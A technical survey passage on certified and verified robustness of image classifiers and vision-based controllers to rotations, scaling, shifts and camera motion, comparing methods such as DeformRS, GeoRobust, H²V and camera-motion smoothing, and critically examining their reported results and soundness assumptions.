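Alfarra and colleagues estimated pA from 100,000 random deformations per image and allowed a failure probability of 0.1%. They trained a separate network for each transformation and noise level. The table gives the best results across the noise levels they tested, with the noise for shifts converted to pixels.

| Images | Transformation | Noise | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
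| MNIST | rotation 30° | uniform, λ = 54° | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation 10° | uniform, λ = 54° | 91.8% |
| ImageNet | rotation 10° | uniform, λ = 108° | 39.0% |
| MNIST | scaling 20% | uniform, λ = 50% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | scaling 20% | uniform, λ = 60% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet | scaling 20% | uniform, λ = 40% | 40.8% |
| MNIST | shift 4 pixels | normal, σ = 5.6 pixels | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | shift 4 pixels | normal, σ = 6.4 pixels | 90.5% |
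| ImageNet | shift 4 pixels | normal, σ = 6.7 pixels | 47.6% |

On ImageNet, most of the lost accuracy comes from the classifier's errors on untransformed images. With λ = 108 degrees, it classifies only 40% of unrotated images correctly, one point more than its certified accuracy for 10-degree rotations. The network for scaling classifies 48.2% of unscaled images correctly, about seven points more than its certified accuracy for 20% scaling.

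Some of the published numbers contradict each other. The main results list 99.2% for 5-pixel shifts on MNIST and 48.2% on ImageNet, both higher than the best 4-pixel values above, although certified accuracy can't rise as the range grows. The table for ImageNet rotations also lists a network with λ = 90 degrees as certifying 24.2% of images at 120 degrees, but the formula can't certify angles larger than λ. The table above omits that network.

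The formula can also underestimate robustness. With λ = 180 degrees, the random angles cover the full circle, so the average is the same whatever angle the attacker chooses, and every correct classification holds for all rotations. The formula doesn't account for this, so it certifies 87.5% of MNIST images at 150 degrees, although 94.6% are classified correctly.

DeformRS took 12.4 seconds to certify robustness to rotations on CIFAR-10, compared with 461.7 seconds for TSS. It is faster because it has no interpolation error to bound, but its guarantee is weaker.

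### Several deformations at once, or every pixel separately

The same certificate works for combinations of transformations. Six numbers can describe any affine deformation, including rotation, scaling, shear and shifts, and Alfarra and colleagues add independent noise to each number. They then calculate the maximum length of the vector of six changes for a given combination. For rotations within 10 degrees, scaling within 20% and shifts of about 4 pixels on MNIST or 5 on CIFAR-10, the maximum is 0.503. The networks' certified radius was at least this large for 79.8% of MNIST images and 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images.

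A network smoothed this way loses some accuracy on simpler transformations. A 10-degree rotation corresponds to a length of 0.247. The best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 are 85.5% for a radius of 0.2 and 77.1% for 0.3, so the best accuracy for 10 degrees lies between them, below the 91.8% of the network trained for rotation alone.

The most general version adds noise to the displacement of each pixel. Its certificate limits the L2 length of the vector of all displacements, which has 2,048 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. With a noise level of 1.6 pixels, 69.5% of CIFAR-10 images had a certified radius of at least 2 pixels. A radius of 2 pixels covers moving a 4 by 4 patch by half a pixel, but it covers shifting the whole image by only a sixteenth of a pixel because all 1,024 pixels move.

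### Bounding how fast the smoothed output changes

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) still requires the transformation to be resolvable. It is meant to replace the separate derivation for each combination of transformations and each type of noise with one numerical procedure. It reports no results for interpolated rotation or scaling because they aren't resolvable.

Let h(γ) be the smoothed classifier's probability for the correct class after the attacker has applied γ. The method bounds the rate at which h can change by a product a(h)·b(γ), in which one factor depends only on the current probability and the other only on the parameter. Define

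Z(h) = ∫ dh / a(h),

and let B(γ) be the integral of b along a path from the untransformed picture to γ. Dividing by a(h) removes the dependence on the probability, so Z can rise by at most B(γ) along the path. To change the answer, the combined probability of the wrong classes must rise from 1 − h(0) to one half. The classifier is therefore robust if

B(γ) < Z(1/2) − Z(1 − h(0)).

The certificate holds for the whole path up to γ, not only its endpoint. It requires the correct class to start with a probability above one half.

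For shifts along one axis with normally distributed noise, Z(h) = σ·Φ⁻¹(h) and B(γ) = |γ|, which gives the known certificate |γ| < σ·Φ⁻¹(h(0)). The factor a(h) matters because the probability changes fastest near one half. With σ = 50 pixels, the probability can fall by 0.8 percentage points per pixel near one half, but by only 0.35 points per pixel at 0.9. For an image with h(0) = 0.9, using the faster rate throughout would certify shifts of up to 50 pixels, while the full calculation certifies up to 64.

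### Computing the bound from samples

For transformations without a convenient formula, the program draws random parameters and calculates the rate at which each resulting picture's log-probability density changes with the attacker's parameter. The smoothed output changes fastest if the base classifier returns the class on exactly the pictures with the highest rates, so the program can find the worst possible classifier by sorting the rates.

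If five pictures have rates of 1.2, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.2, and the probability is 40%, the worst classifier accepts the first two pictures, which gives a rate of (1.2 + 0.5)/5 = 0.34. A running sum over the sorted rates gives the bounds for all other probabilities.

The program repeats this on a grid of attack parameters, separates the results into the factors a and b, and computes Z and B by summing values and interpolating between them. It does this once per transformation, because the bounds don't depend on the network's outputs. For shifts this took 33 seconds. Certifying 500 ImageNet images then took 1,452 seconds, or about three seconds each.

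The certificate doesn't account for errors from the finite samples and the grid. Korzh and colleagues estimate the size of these errors and find that adding samples changes the curves very little. A coarse grid makes B too large, which is safe, but it also makes Z too large, which can inflate the certified range. The stated confidence of 99.9% covers only the estimate of h(0) from 1,000 random transformations.

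### Shifts and combinations on ImageNet

Korzh and colleagues tested shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, a quarter of the picture's width, with a noise level of 50 pixels. They certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 45% for GSmooth and 28% for TSS. The attacker and dataset are the same for all three methods, but so is the formula they reduce to for shifts, so the gain must come from differences in training or testing rather than from the new bound.

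The numerical procedure helps more with combinations of transformations. With the same shifts and a brightness change of up to 0.2, General Lipschitz certified 46% of the images and TSS certified 2%. For shifts within 25 pixels combined with contrast changes within 20%, certified accuracy was only 9%, because the noise often pushed the probability of the correct class below one half.

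## Searching for the worst transformation with a guarantee

Korzh and colleagues could compute certified ranges because random noise limits how fast a smoothed classifier's output changes. An ordinary network has no such built-in limit, but its output still changes at a finite rate as the image rotates. If that rate were known, one could run the network at a limited number of angles and draw a conclusion about all the angles in between, without defining a pixel region or carrying bounds through the layers.

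The quantity to search is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(θ) = f_c(g(θ)) − max f_i(g(θ)), taken over all i other than c.

The network classifies the image correctly at θ when the margin m(θ) is positive, so the image is robust if the smallest margin over the parameter range is positive. DeepG uses Lipschitz constants similarly, but for single pixels.

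### A minimum from seven evaluations

Suppose the margin changes by at most K = 0.5 per degree, and the angle ranges from −10 to 10 degrees. We can split this range into five cells of 4 degrees and run the network at the centre of each. Every angle in a cell is within 2 degrees of the centre, so the margin can fall at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 below its value at the centre.

| Cell | Margin at the centre | Lower bound for the cell |
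|---|---|---|
| −10° to −6° | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| −6° to −2° | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| −2° to 2° | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2° to 6° | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 6° to 10° | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Only the last cell is still open. Cutting it in half requires two more evaluations, at the new centres of 7 and 9 degrees. If the margins there are 1.2 and 0.7, the lower bounds for the two halves are 0.7 and 0.2, because the margin can now fall by at most 0.5 between a centre and an edge. The lowest bound over the whole range is 0.2, which is positive, so the network classifies the image correctly at every angle in the range.

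Every evaluation uses an image that has actually been rotated, so the search avoids the superimposed images that caused problems for the linear verifiers. A large network only makes each evaluation slower. The search uses only the network's scores.

The number of grid points needed grows rapidly with the number of parameters. In the example, the angle can change the margin by up to 0.5 × 20 = 10 over the whole range. Suppose every other parameter can change it by as much over its own range. The possible drops add up, so a uniform grid that keeps the total drop within a cell to 0.5 needs 10 points for one parameter, 20 × 20 = 400 for two, 27,000 for three and about 2.6 million for four. Refining only the doubtful cells, as above, avoids much of this work, but not near the minimum. If K doubles, a four-parameter grid needs 16 times as many points.

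Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Lipschitz verification* that one can't simply read a real network's Lipschitz constant K off its parameters. Calculating the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, so the computing time can become impractically long as the network grows. A valid but crude constant is easy to get by multiplying the largest factors by which the individual layers can stretch a distance. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a constant of 1,024, even though there may be no image for which all ten worst cases occur at once. With a constant that large, the search is infeasible for more than one or two transformation parameters.

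### How GeoRobust divides the parameter space

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a program that does not use the Lipschitz constant during the search. It builds on DIRECT, an optimisation algorithm that Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published in 1993. Its four parameters are rotation, uniform scaling, and horizontal and vertical shifts. GeoRobust rescales each parameter's range to the same length, so the search space is a four-dimensional cube with the untransformed picture at its centre.

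With two parameters, the cube is a square. GeoRobust evaluates the margin at the centre and at four other points, each a third of the side length to the left, right, above or below. If the lowest of these four margins is on the left or right, GeoRobust cuts the square into three upright strips, then cuts only the middle strip into three small squares. The point with the lowest of the four margins is now the centre of one of the two full-height strips. Large boxes are more likely to be divided again soon, so the search tends to evaluate more points around the best one found.

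The program chooses a box to examine next only if some constant K would give that box the lowest lower bound. The lower bound for a box is the margin at its centre minus K times half its longest side. Suppose three boxes have half-sides of 1/6, 1/18 and 1/54 and margins of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9. The smallest box has the lowest bound for K below 2.7, the middle one for K between 2.7 and 4.5, and the largest for K above 4.5, so all three meet the condition. If the middle box had a margin of 1.2, no K would give it the lowest bound, and the program would not choose it yet. A second condition rules out boxes that could improve on the lowest margin found so far by only a tiny fraction.

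DIRECT normally selects only a few boxes to divide in each round, to limit the number of evaluations. A GPU can evaluate a batch of images in barely more time than a single image, so Wang and colleagues also divide boxes that nearly meet the selection rule.

### What the guarantee assumes

At least one of the largest boxes qualifies in every round. The program therefore divides every box sooner or later, and if the margin is a continuous function of the parameters, the search must eventually come close to the true minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that bilinear interpolation changes a picture at a bounded rate. For the network itself they rely on earlier work showing that convolutional networks and vision transformers (which process a picture as a sequence of patches) have Lipschitz constants. If K is the constant for the rescaled search space and n the number of parameters, their theorem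 puts the lowest margin found after T rounds above the true minimum by less than

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n).

A user can't work out from the theorem when to stop, because K is unknown. The guarantee is also weak for a search of realistic length. With K = 10 and four parameters, 3,000 rounds guarantee only that the gap is below 1.35, and this bound is larger than the smallest margin in the worked example. In a test on ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, GeoRobust made a few thousand evaluations in total, and each round takes several evaluations.

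GeoRobust therefore reports an estimated lower bound as well. It records the slope of the margin between each box centre and the new points around it, keeps the steepest slope K̂ found anywhere, and computes

lowest margin found − K̂ · ½ · (sum of the side lengths of the box where it lies).

If the result is positive, the program counts the image as verified. The result is a real lower bound only if the true minimum lies in the box with the lowest margin found, a condition Wang and colleagues state, and K̂ is at least as large as the true rate of change in that box. The worked example took its bound from the worst of all the cells, but GeoRobust bounds only this one box, and a larger box with a slightly higher margin at its centre could contain a lower minimum.

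The formula also applies one slope to all the parameters, although angles, shifts and scale factors have different units. If scaling produces the steepest slope, multiplying that slope by the width of the angle interval can make the bound much lower than necessary. This slack depends on the choice of units, so it can't be relied on to compensate for an underestimate of K̂.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks

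The main experiment combines rotations within 20 degrees, scaling within 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction. In Wang and colleagues' printed formula, the scale factor multiplies the cosines of the rotation but not the sines. If the program uses this formula, a 20-degree rotation with a factor of 0.9 becomes a 22-degree rotation with a factor of 0.91.

They ran GeoRobust on 18 networks that other people had already trained. Ten of them are shown here:

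| Network | Accuracy without transformation | Accuracy under the worst transformation found | Verified by the estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 73.6% | 28.2% | 24.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 75.0% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| ResNet34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Wide ResNet50 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ResNet101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
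| ResNet152 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| BEiT, large | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

The third column is the reliable part of these results, since accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on robustness, while the last column is an estimate. For Swin and ResNet50, more than 20% of the images count in the third column but not in the last, because neither an error nor a positive bound was found for them.

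Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters are more robust and that depth helps more than width. ResNet101 beats the wider ResNet50 despite having fewer parameters, but ResNet152 is no better than ResNet101, and a vision transformer with 88 million parameters reaches only 19%. The networks were also trained differently, so either conclusion is hard to draw from 18 examples.

On ResNet50, the search took 2.4 seconds per image with one parameter and 4.5 seconds with four, while TSS had needed about 1,200 seconds for a single transformation. By the theorem, the number of rounds needed for a given precision grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Since the running time less than doubled, the guaranteed precision is lower with four parameters than with one.

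For single transformations, Wang and colleagues used networks that Li and colleagues had released with TSS. On CIFAR-10, GeoRobust verified 74.8% of the images for rotations within 10 degrees, compared with 70.6% for TSS, and 66.4% for rotations within 30 degrees, compared with 63.6%. The two programs don't certify quite the same thing, because TSS gives a guarantee for a smoothed classifier, while GeoRobust appears to have tested the base networks without smoothing.

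In all five of these tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, GeoRobust's verified share equalled the accuracy under a fine grid search, which Wang and colleagues treat as the ground truth. A fine grid is convincing when there is only one parameter. On ImageNet, the two results sometimes differ. For shifts alone, GeoRobust verified 57% of images, while accuracy under the grid search was 59%. Either GeoRobust found errors that the grid missed, or its estimated bound failed to verify some images that are robust. With all four parameters, the same comparison gives 46% for ResNet50 under both methods, but the table of 18 networks gives 54% accuracy under attack and 31% verified for the same ranges. A different choice of test images could explain part of this discrepancy, which Wang and colleagues don't discuss.

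### One curve through all the parameters

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) handles several parameters differently. Its method, H²V, runs a single curve through the whole parameter space and searches along it, which reduces the problem to one variable.

The curve is a Hilbert curve. Its construction divides a square into four quarters and connects them in an order in which each quarter shares a side with the next. It then divides every quarter the same way, links the pieces, and repeats this without end. The limit is a continuous curve that passes through every point of the square. A number t between 0 and 1 gives a position along the curve, and each t corresponds to a pair of parameters, such as an angle and a scale factor.

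Points that are close together on the curve are also close together in the square, but not in proportion. After k rounds of division, the curve spends a stretch of length 1/4ᵏ in each small square, and the square's side is 1/2ᵏ. Moving a distance h along the curve can therefore move the parameters by a multiple of √h. For small h this is far more than h, so the margin has no Lipschitz constant along the curve. It satisfies a weaker rule, the Hölder condition:

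|m(t) − m(t′)| ≤ C · |t − t′|^(1/n),

where n is again the number of parameters. The search works as before with this rule in place of the Lipschitz one. If the curve has N equal pieces and the program evaluates the middle of each, the margin can fall by at most C · (1/(2N))^(1/n) within a piece.

The curve simplifies the search because the program only has to keep a list of intervals, but the number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Even if C stayed at 10 for any number of parameters, keeping the drop to 0.5 would take 10 evaluations for one parameter, 200 for two and 80,000 for four.

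C is as hard to know as K, so H²V estimates it and refines the estimate repeatedly during the search. The obvious estimate is the largest value of |m(t) − m(t′)| / |t − t′|^(1/n) over the points evaluated so far. New evaluations can raise this estimate but never lower it.

Zhang and colleagues tested H²V on ImageNet networks from ResNet34 to ResNet152 and on vision transformers, and claim state-of-the-art scalability for geometric transformations. They also applied it to networks that classify video clips from the Kinetics and UCF101 datasets, and describe this as the first robustness validation of large video networks against geometric transformations over long sequences of frames. The search covers only the transformation's parameters, so it has no more dimensions for a clip than for a single image if the same few parameters describe the change in every frame.

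### When the estimated constant is too small

The worked example also shows how an estimate of K can fail. Among the first five margins, the steepest slope is between 4 and 8 degrees, where the margin falls from 2.2 to 0.8, or 0.35 per degree. A program that used this slope as K would allow for a fall of only 0.7 within a cell. The bound for the last cell would be 0.1, and the program would declare the image robust after five evaluations. But another network could have the same five margins and then lose 0.5 per degree from 8 degrees onwards. At 10 degrees its margin would be −0.2, and it would misclassify the image.

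Any error in an estimate like this makes it too low, which is unsafe. The slope between two points is the average of the slopes along the way, so it can't exceed the true maximum. More evaluations bring the estimate closer to that maximum. Wang and colleagues observed this in their test on ResNet50, where the lower bound changed whenever the program found a steeper slope. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor helps, but no factor is large enough for every network, because a function can match any finite set of evaluations and still have a narrow dip between them.

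Slopes measured along one parameter at a time can also mispredict the combined effect of two transformations. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) traces this weakness to bilinear interpolation. For a pixel with a brightness of 0.5, a left neighbour of 0.2 and a right neighbour of 0.4, reading a tenth of a pixel to the right lowers the value by 0.01, and reading a tenth of a pixel to the left lowers it by 0.03. If a small rotation moves the source point a tenth of a pixel to the right and a small shift moves it back, the value doesn't change, but adding the two separate effects predicts a drop of 0.04.

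Such terms can also add up the other way across many pixels. Suppose that near the untransformed picture the margin is m₀ + |a + b| − |a| − |b|, where a is the rotation and b the shift in suitable units. If either is 0, the margin is m₀, so varying one parameter at a time from the untransformed picture shows no change. At a = 0.3 and b = −0.3, however, the margin has fallen by 0.6. GeoRobust's first evaluations all lie on the axes through the untransformed picture, so they would miss this drop. Later boxes have centres away from the axes and could reveal it.

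Bounja and Sakat measured how much the combined terms help predict whether a transformation changes a network's answer. On 256 ImageNet-style photographs with 64 transformations each, predictions were wrong in 12.0% of cases when they only added up the separate effects, and in 10.2% when they included the combined terms. In a search for harmful transformations on CIFAR-10, their formula led to 51 changed answers, compared with 41 using only the separate effects. They don't claim to certify networks, and predictions that are wrong about 10% of the time couldn't support such a claim.

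Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search may settle on a local minimum and that H²V can then report a wrong result. They say current methods share this weakness. They prove that H²V is sound under certain conditions and use heuristics to reduce the risk where those conditions don't hold. They found no incorrect results on a large set of problems from SoundnessBench and VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition.

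SoundnessBench is the more informative test because it contains problems with hidden counterexamples, and a program that calls one of these problems robust is wrong. In VNN-COMP, a problem counts as robust if no participant finds a counterexample, so a false claim of robustness can go unnoticed. This happened in 2023, when one verifier reported a whole set of vision transformer problems as proved, but the results turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how it used an external solver. A clean record is also weak evidence against rare failures. A method that was wrong on 1% of problems would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without an error.

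Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who need certification for aircraft, set aside both randomized smoothing and "unsound methods" for geometric robustness because they require guarantees that are deterministic and sound. A bound that uses an estimated Lipschitz constant is deterministic in the sense that the same run gives the same answer, but it isn't sound. It is also weaker in one respect than a smoothing certificate, which comes with a stated probability of error. Giving such a probability for an estimated constant requires further assumptions about the network.

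The objection is to estimating the Lipschitz constant, not to Lipschitz optimisation itself, which DeepG and Super-DeepG also use. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, also treat a valid upper bound on the constant as what makes their bounds sound. They can derive one, as DeepG does, because the function they optimise is the brightness of a single pixel, which does not depend on the network. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who developed H²V with Zhang, also co-authored this paper, in which they returned to bounding pixels and running a verifier for formal verification.

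## From rotating a picture to moving a camera

Rotating a picture in software uses only the pixels already in it, so a certificate for that change doesn't automatically cover a camera that turns and takes a new picture.

One difference is that a moving camera measures the light again instead of interpolating between recorded pixels. Suppose a tiny lamp lights up a single pixel, so that a row of the picture has the values 0, 1, 0, 0. Shifting the picture by half a pixel with bilinear interpolation gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A camera that moves enough to shift the image by the same amount may record 0, 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1, 0, depending on where inside the pixel the lamp was. The first picture doesn't contain that information.

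Depth matters as soon as the camera changes position. For example, a camera might take pictures 32 pixels wide and have a focal length, the distance from lens to sensor, of 50 pixels. If it moves 10 centimetres sideways, an object 1 metre away moves by 50 × 0.1 / 1 = 5 pixels in the picture, and an object 10 metres away moves by half a pixel. Shifting the old picture would move both by the same amount. The camera's move also reveals background that the near object hid in the old picture.

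New scenery also appears at the edges. If this camera turns 5 degrees to the side, nearly 5 of the 32 columns in the new picture show scenery that was outside the old one. A program has to fill those columns with black or with copies of other pixels.

### Flat scenes seen from another position

Durand and colleagues bound the pixels for a moving camera in a case where geometry alone determines where everything goes. If the camera looks at a flat surface, each point of the old picture has exactly one place in the new one, and the mapping between them is called a homography. It is a 3 by 3 matrix:

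H = K · (R − t·nᵀ/d) · K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and the centre of the picture. R is the camera's rotation, and t is its change of position. The vector n is perpendicular to the surface, and d is the distance from the camera to the surface. Multiplying H by (x, y, 1) gives three numbers (a, b, c), and the point's new position is (a/c, b/c). Dividing by c produces perspective, which makes distant things look smaller.

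The term t·nᵀ/d accounts for depth. It disappears if the camera turns without changing its position, so the formula then holds for any scene, flat or not. For a turn to the side (yaw) by an angle ψ, the pixel at (i, j) takes its value from the point

x = f · (f·sin ψ + i·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − i·sin ψ),  y = f · j / (f·cos ψ − i·sin ψ),

where f is the focal length and the origin is at the centre of the picture. With f = 50 and a turn of 5 degrees, the pixel at (10, 10) reads from (14.63, 10.22) and the pixel at (−10, 10) from (−5.53, 9.87). One side of the picture therefore stretches and the other shrinks, which no rotation or shift of the picture reproduces.

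From here the method follows PWL, the piecewise linear method of Batten and colleagues, except for the Lipschitz constant. Durand and colleagues differentiate the formulas for x and y and derive a short list of angles at which the source point can move fastest, so the program only has to evaluate those. In the example, a source point moves horizontally by at most 1.03 pixels per degree. If neighbouring pixels differ by at most 0.2, this movement changes the brightness by at most 0.21 per degree. The vertical movement adds about 0.02, and the slope of the fitted line also adds to the total.

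The formulas are undefined where f·cos ψ = i·sin ψ, because the denominator is then 0. Durand and colleagues found that this happens only at angles between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the ranges they test.

They report bounds up to 7% tighter than PWL's and running times up to 89% shorter, but in different tests. Both tests used ordinary rotations of CIFAR-10 pictures, because PWL doesn't support changes of perspective. For rotations within 5 degrees, the time per image fell from 910 to 99 seconds, but the area between the bounds shrank by only 1%. Within 20 degrees, the area shrank by 7% and the time fell from 891 to 531 seconds. In April 2026 they also corrected the PWL code, which had left the slope of the fitted line out of the Lipschitz constant. This omission can make the constant too small, which would make the bounds unsound. It is unclear whether the published results come from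 the corrected code.

### Where flatness holds

Traffic signs, road markings, runways and the work surface in front of a robot arm are close to flat, but everything else in the picture also has to lie in the same plane. If the example camera moves 1 metre sideways, a sign 5 metres away shifts by 10 pixels in the picture and a tree 25 metres away shifts by 2. A homography computed for the sign shifts the tree by 10 pixels as well, so the certificate covers a picture the camera would never take. Durand and colleagues also assume that nothing moves in front of the surface and that the lens distortion is known.

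They tested networks from the annual verification competition on 100 images per dataset. The table gives the percentage proved robust, for the first network listed in each dataset:

| Camera motion | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting around the line of sight (roll) | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Turning up or down (pitch) | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Turning to the side (yaw) | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
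| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

On a laptop, computing the bounds took 42 seconds per image on MNIST, 31 minutes on CIFAR-10 and about 5 minutes on the traffic signs. Running the verifier added 8 seconds, 41 seconds and 89 minutes, respectively. For the signs, 178 runs reached the time limit without a result.

The table doesn't establish Durand and colleagues' conclusion that the networks can be highly vulnerable to camera motion, because failing to prove robustness doesn't show that a network makes an error. The tests treat each range of motion as a single piece, and the verifier VENUS's proof can fail because of pictures in the pixel region that no camera position produces. On MNIST, the share proved robust to yaw falls from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10. Some of this decline probably comes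 from bounds that loosen as the range grows.

The movements in metres are also hard to interpret. Handwritten digits have no camera or distance, so Durand and colleagues had to choose a focal length. Their simplified formulas treat the picture as level ground viewed by a camera pointed straight ahead. The ground in such a view lies only below the horizon, which runs through the middle of the picture. The formula for forward movement, applied to the whole picture, enlarges one half and shrinks the other. If the tests used these formulas, as the discussion of the results suggests, the rows for forward and vertical movement cover changes that no real scene would show.

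How the edges are filled affects the result less than one might expect. For yaw within 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, the share of images proved robust was 34% with black pixels and 42% with mirrored ones. Within 5 degrees, it stayed between 7% and 9% for all five kinds of filling, none of which is real scenery.

### Smoothing over camera positions

Simulating camera motion in a scene with depth requires a model of the scene's geometry. In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a dense point cloud, a list of coloured points in space that covers every surface in a room. A program computes the picture from any camera position by projecting all the points onto the sensor and giving each pixel the colour of the nearest point that lands there. Near objects therefore hide far ones correctly, and the point cloud supplies the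 scenery that comes into view at the edges.

The smoothed classifier averages the base classifier's class probabilities over pictures taken from random camera positions around the current one. For one kind of movement, the certified distance or angle comes from the same formula as in smoothing over picture rotations. There is no interpolation error to bound, because moving the camera twice leads to the same place as moving it once by the combined amount, and the program computes each picture afresh from the points.

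The theorem also covers a change of position combined with a turn about a fixed axis, assuming that the parameters of successive movements can be added. This isn't true in general, because "forward" points in a different direction once the camera has turned. All the tests use one type of movement at a time, for which adding the parameters is exact.

Hu and colleagues built a simulated dataset called MetaRoom, with 20 household objects on a table and points 2.5 millimetres apart. Its test set contains 120 pictures taken 2.8 metres from the centre. They drew 1,000 random camera positions per picture and certified with 99% confidence. The results below are for a ResNet-50 trained on randomly moved views. The attack tries 100 evenly spaced positions in the range.

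| Camera motion | Range | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and back | 10 cm each way | 86.7% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | 5 cm each way | 86.7% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Up and down | 5 cm each way | 94.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Roll | 7° each way | 95.0% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | 2.5° each way | 94.2% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | 2.5° each way | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

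In every row the noise level equals the range, so a picture passes if the correct class has a probability of at least 84%. The certified accuracies are close to those under attack, so a better proof could raise them only slightly.

The method is harder to use outside the simulator because the classifier needs pictures from many nearby positions for every prediction. A robot would have to shake its camera, or compute the pictures from a map of the room that already contains the object. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such a map, a point cloud, may be hard to obtain. They also tested a real robot arm with a camera in its hand, using 10 random positions per prediction instead of 1,000, but did not certify any of those predictions. Under movements of up to 1.25 centimetres or 2.5 degrees, smoothing improved the result by one to four views out of 114 for five kinds of movement and by none for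 pitch.

### Pixel noise between known views

The second method adds noise to the pixels, so the classifier needs only the picture. In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the point cloud only for the proof. They compute pictures at evenly spaced camera positions and check that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for all of them. The proof then has to cover the positions in between.

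Each pixel takes its colour from a single point, so its value stays constant as the camera moves, then jumps. If neighbouring camera positions are close enough together, every pixel of a picture taken between them has the value it has in one of the two neighbouring pictures. If those two pictures are an L2 distance D apart, the squared distances from the picture in between to each of them add up to D², so the nearer one is at most D/√2 away. When D is 0.6, this is 0.42, so a pixel-noise certificate of radius 0.64 around each neighbouring picture covers the picture in between.

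The abstract reports about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the computed pictures. The introduction's comparison with camera-motion smoothing could also mean that the figure is 80% of that method's accuracy. A variant replaces the point cloud of the whole room with one from a single view, which a depth camera can record. This requires an assumption about the surfaces hidden from that view.

Both certificates are probabilistic. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that probabilistic certificates aren't enough for safety-critical uses because some will be false. It extends deterministic network verifiers to camera motion, again using a dense point cloud.

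Deterministic verifiers have so far worked on much smaller movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes problems based on MetaRoom, with networks of four and six layers and pictures of 32 by 56 pixels. The camera moves by amounts such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Smoothing certified movements of 10 centimetres each way, and covering that range would take 10,000 of the 0.01-millimetre problems per picture. The verified movements are probably this small partly because pixels jump from one value to another, and a straight line can't follow a jump closely.

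### Several moving objects and one control action

A camera can also stay still while the objects in front of it move differently from one another. Estornell and colleagues verify controllers, which are networks that take an image and return an action, such as a push to the left. One of their test systems is Acrobot, a simulated pair of arms joined end to end. The first arm rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates about the end of the first. The second arm's transformation therefore combines its own rotation with a shift that depends on the first arm's angle.

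Each arm has its own picture and a mask, a number α for each pixel that is 1 where the arm covers it and 0 where it doesn't. The pixel in the finished picture is

B·(1 − α₁)·(1 − α₂) + α₁·Y₁·(1 − α₂) + α₂·Y₂,

where B is the background and Y₁ and Y₂ are the brightnesses of the arms. If the first arm has a brightness of 0.2 and covers a pixel completely, and the second has 0.6 and covers half of it, the result is 0.2·0.5 + 0.6·0.5 = 0.4. DeepG bounds each arm and each mask separately, and a modified CROWN combines them into linear bounds on the whole picture.

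The verifier then bounds the controller's action. Suppose the first arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees and the second's is between 10 and 13. The controller could receive any of infinitely many pictures, and the bounds contain every action it could output. A model of the arms' physics turns these actions into bounds on the next angles and speeds, and the calculation repeats from there. The certificate is a box around all the states the system can reach after several steps, which can be checked for dangerous states. The driving experiment of Yang and colleagues bounded the steering angle for single photographs but did not calculate the car's subsequent motion.

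For pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the observation took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 for a pole balanced on a cart and 26 for Acrobot. The boxes grow with every step because each one contains some states the system can't reach. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) also verifies actions, and uses training that directly shrinks the bounds on a network's output.

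The method of Estornell and colleagues requires a model of the physics and a scene that separates into known objects. Both are available in these simulations of flat shapes. The researchers say a real system would need further guarantees linking it to the simulation.

### From recognising a runway to finding it

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues name runway detection as the aim of Super-DeepG but evaluate only classifiers. Durand and colleagues come closer with a network that decides whether a runway is visible. They shrank images from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, to 32 by 32 pixels so the verifier could handle them, and left out images in which the runway covers between 1 and 25 pixels. The network classified 594 of 656 test images correctly and missed 26 of 187 runways.

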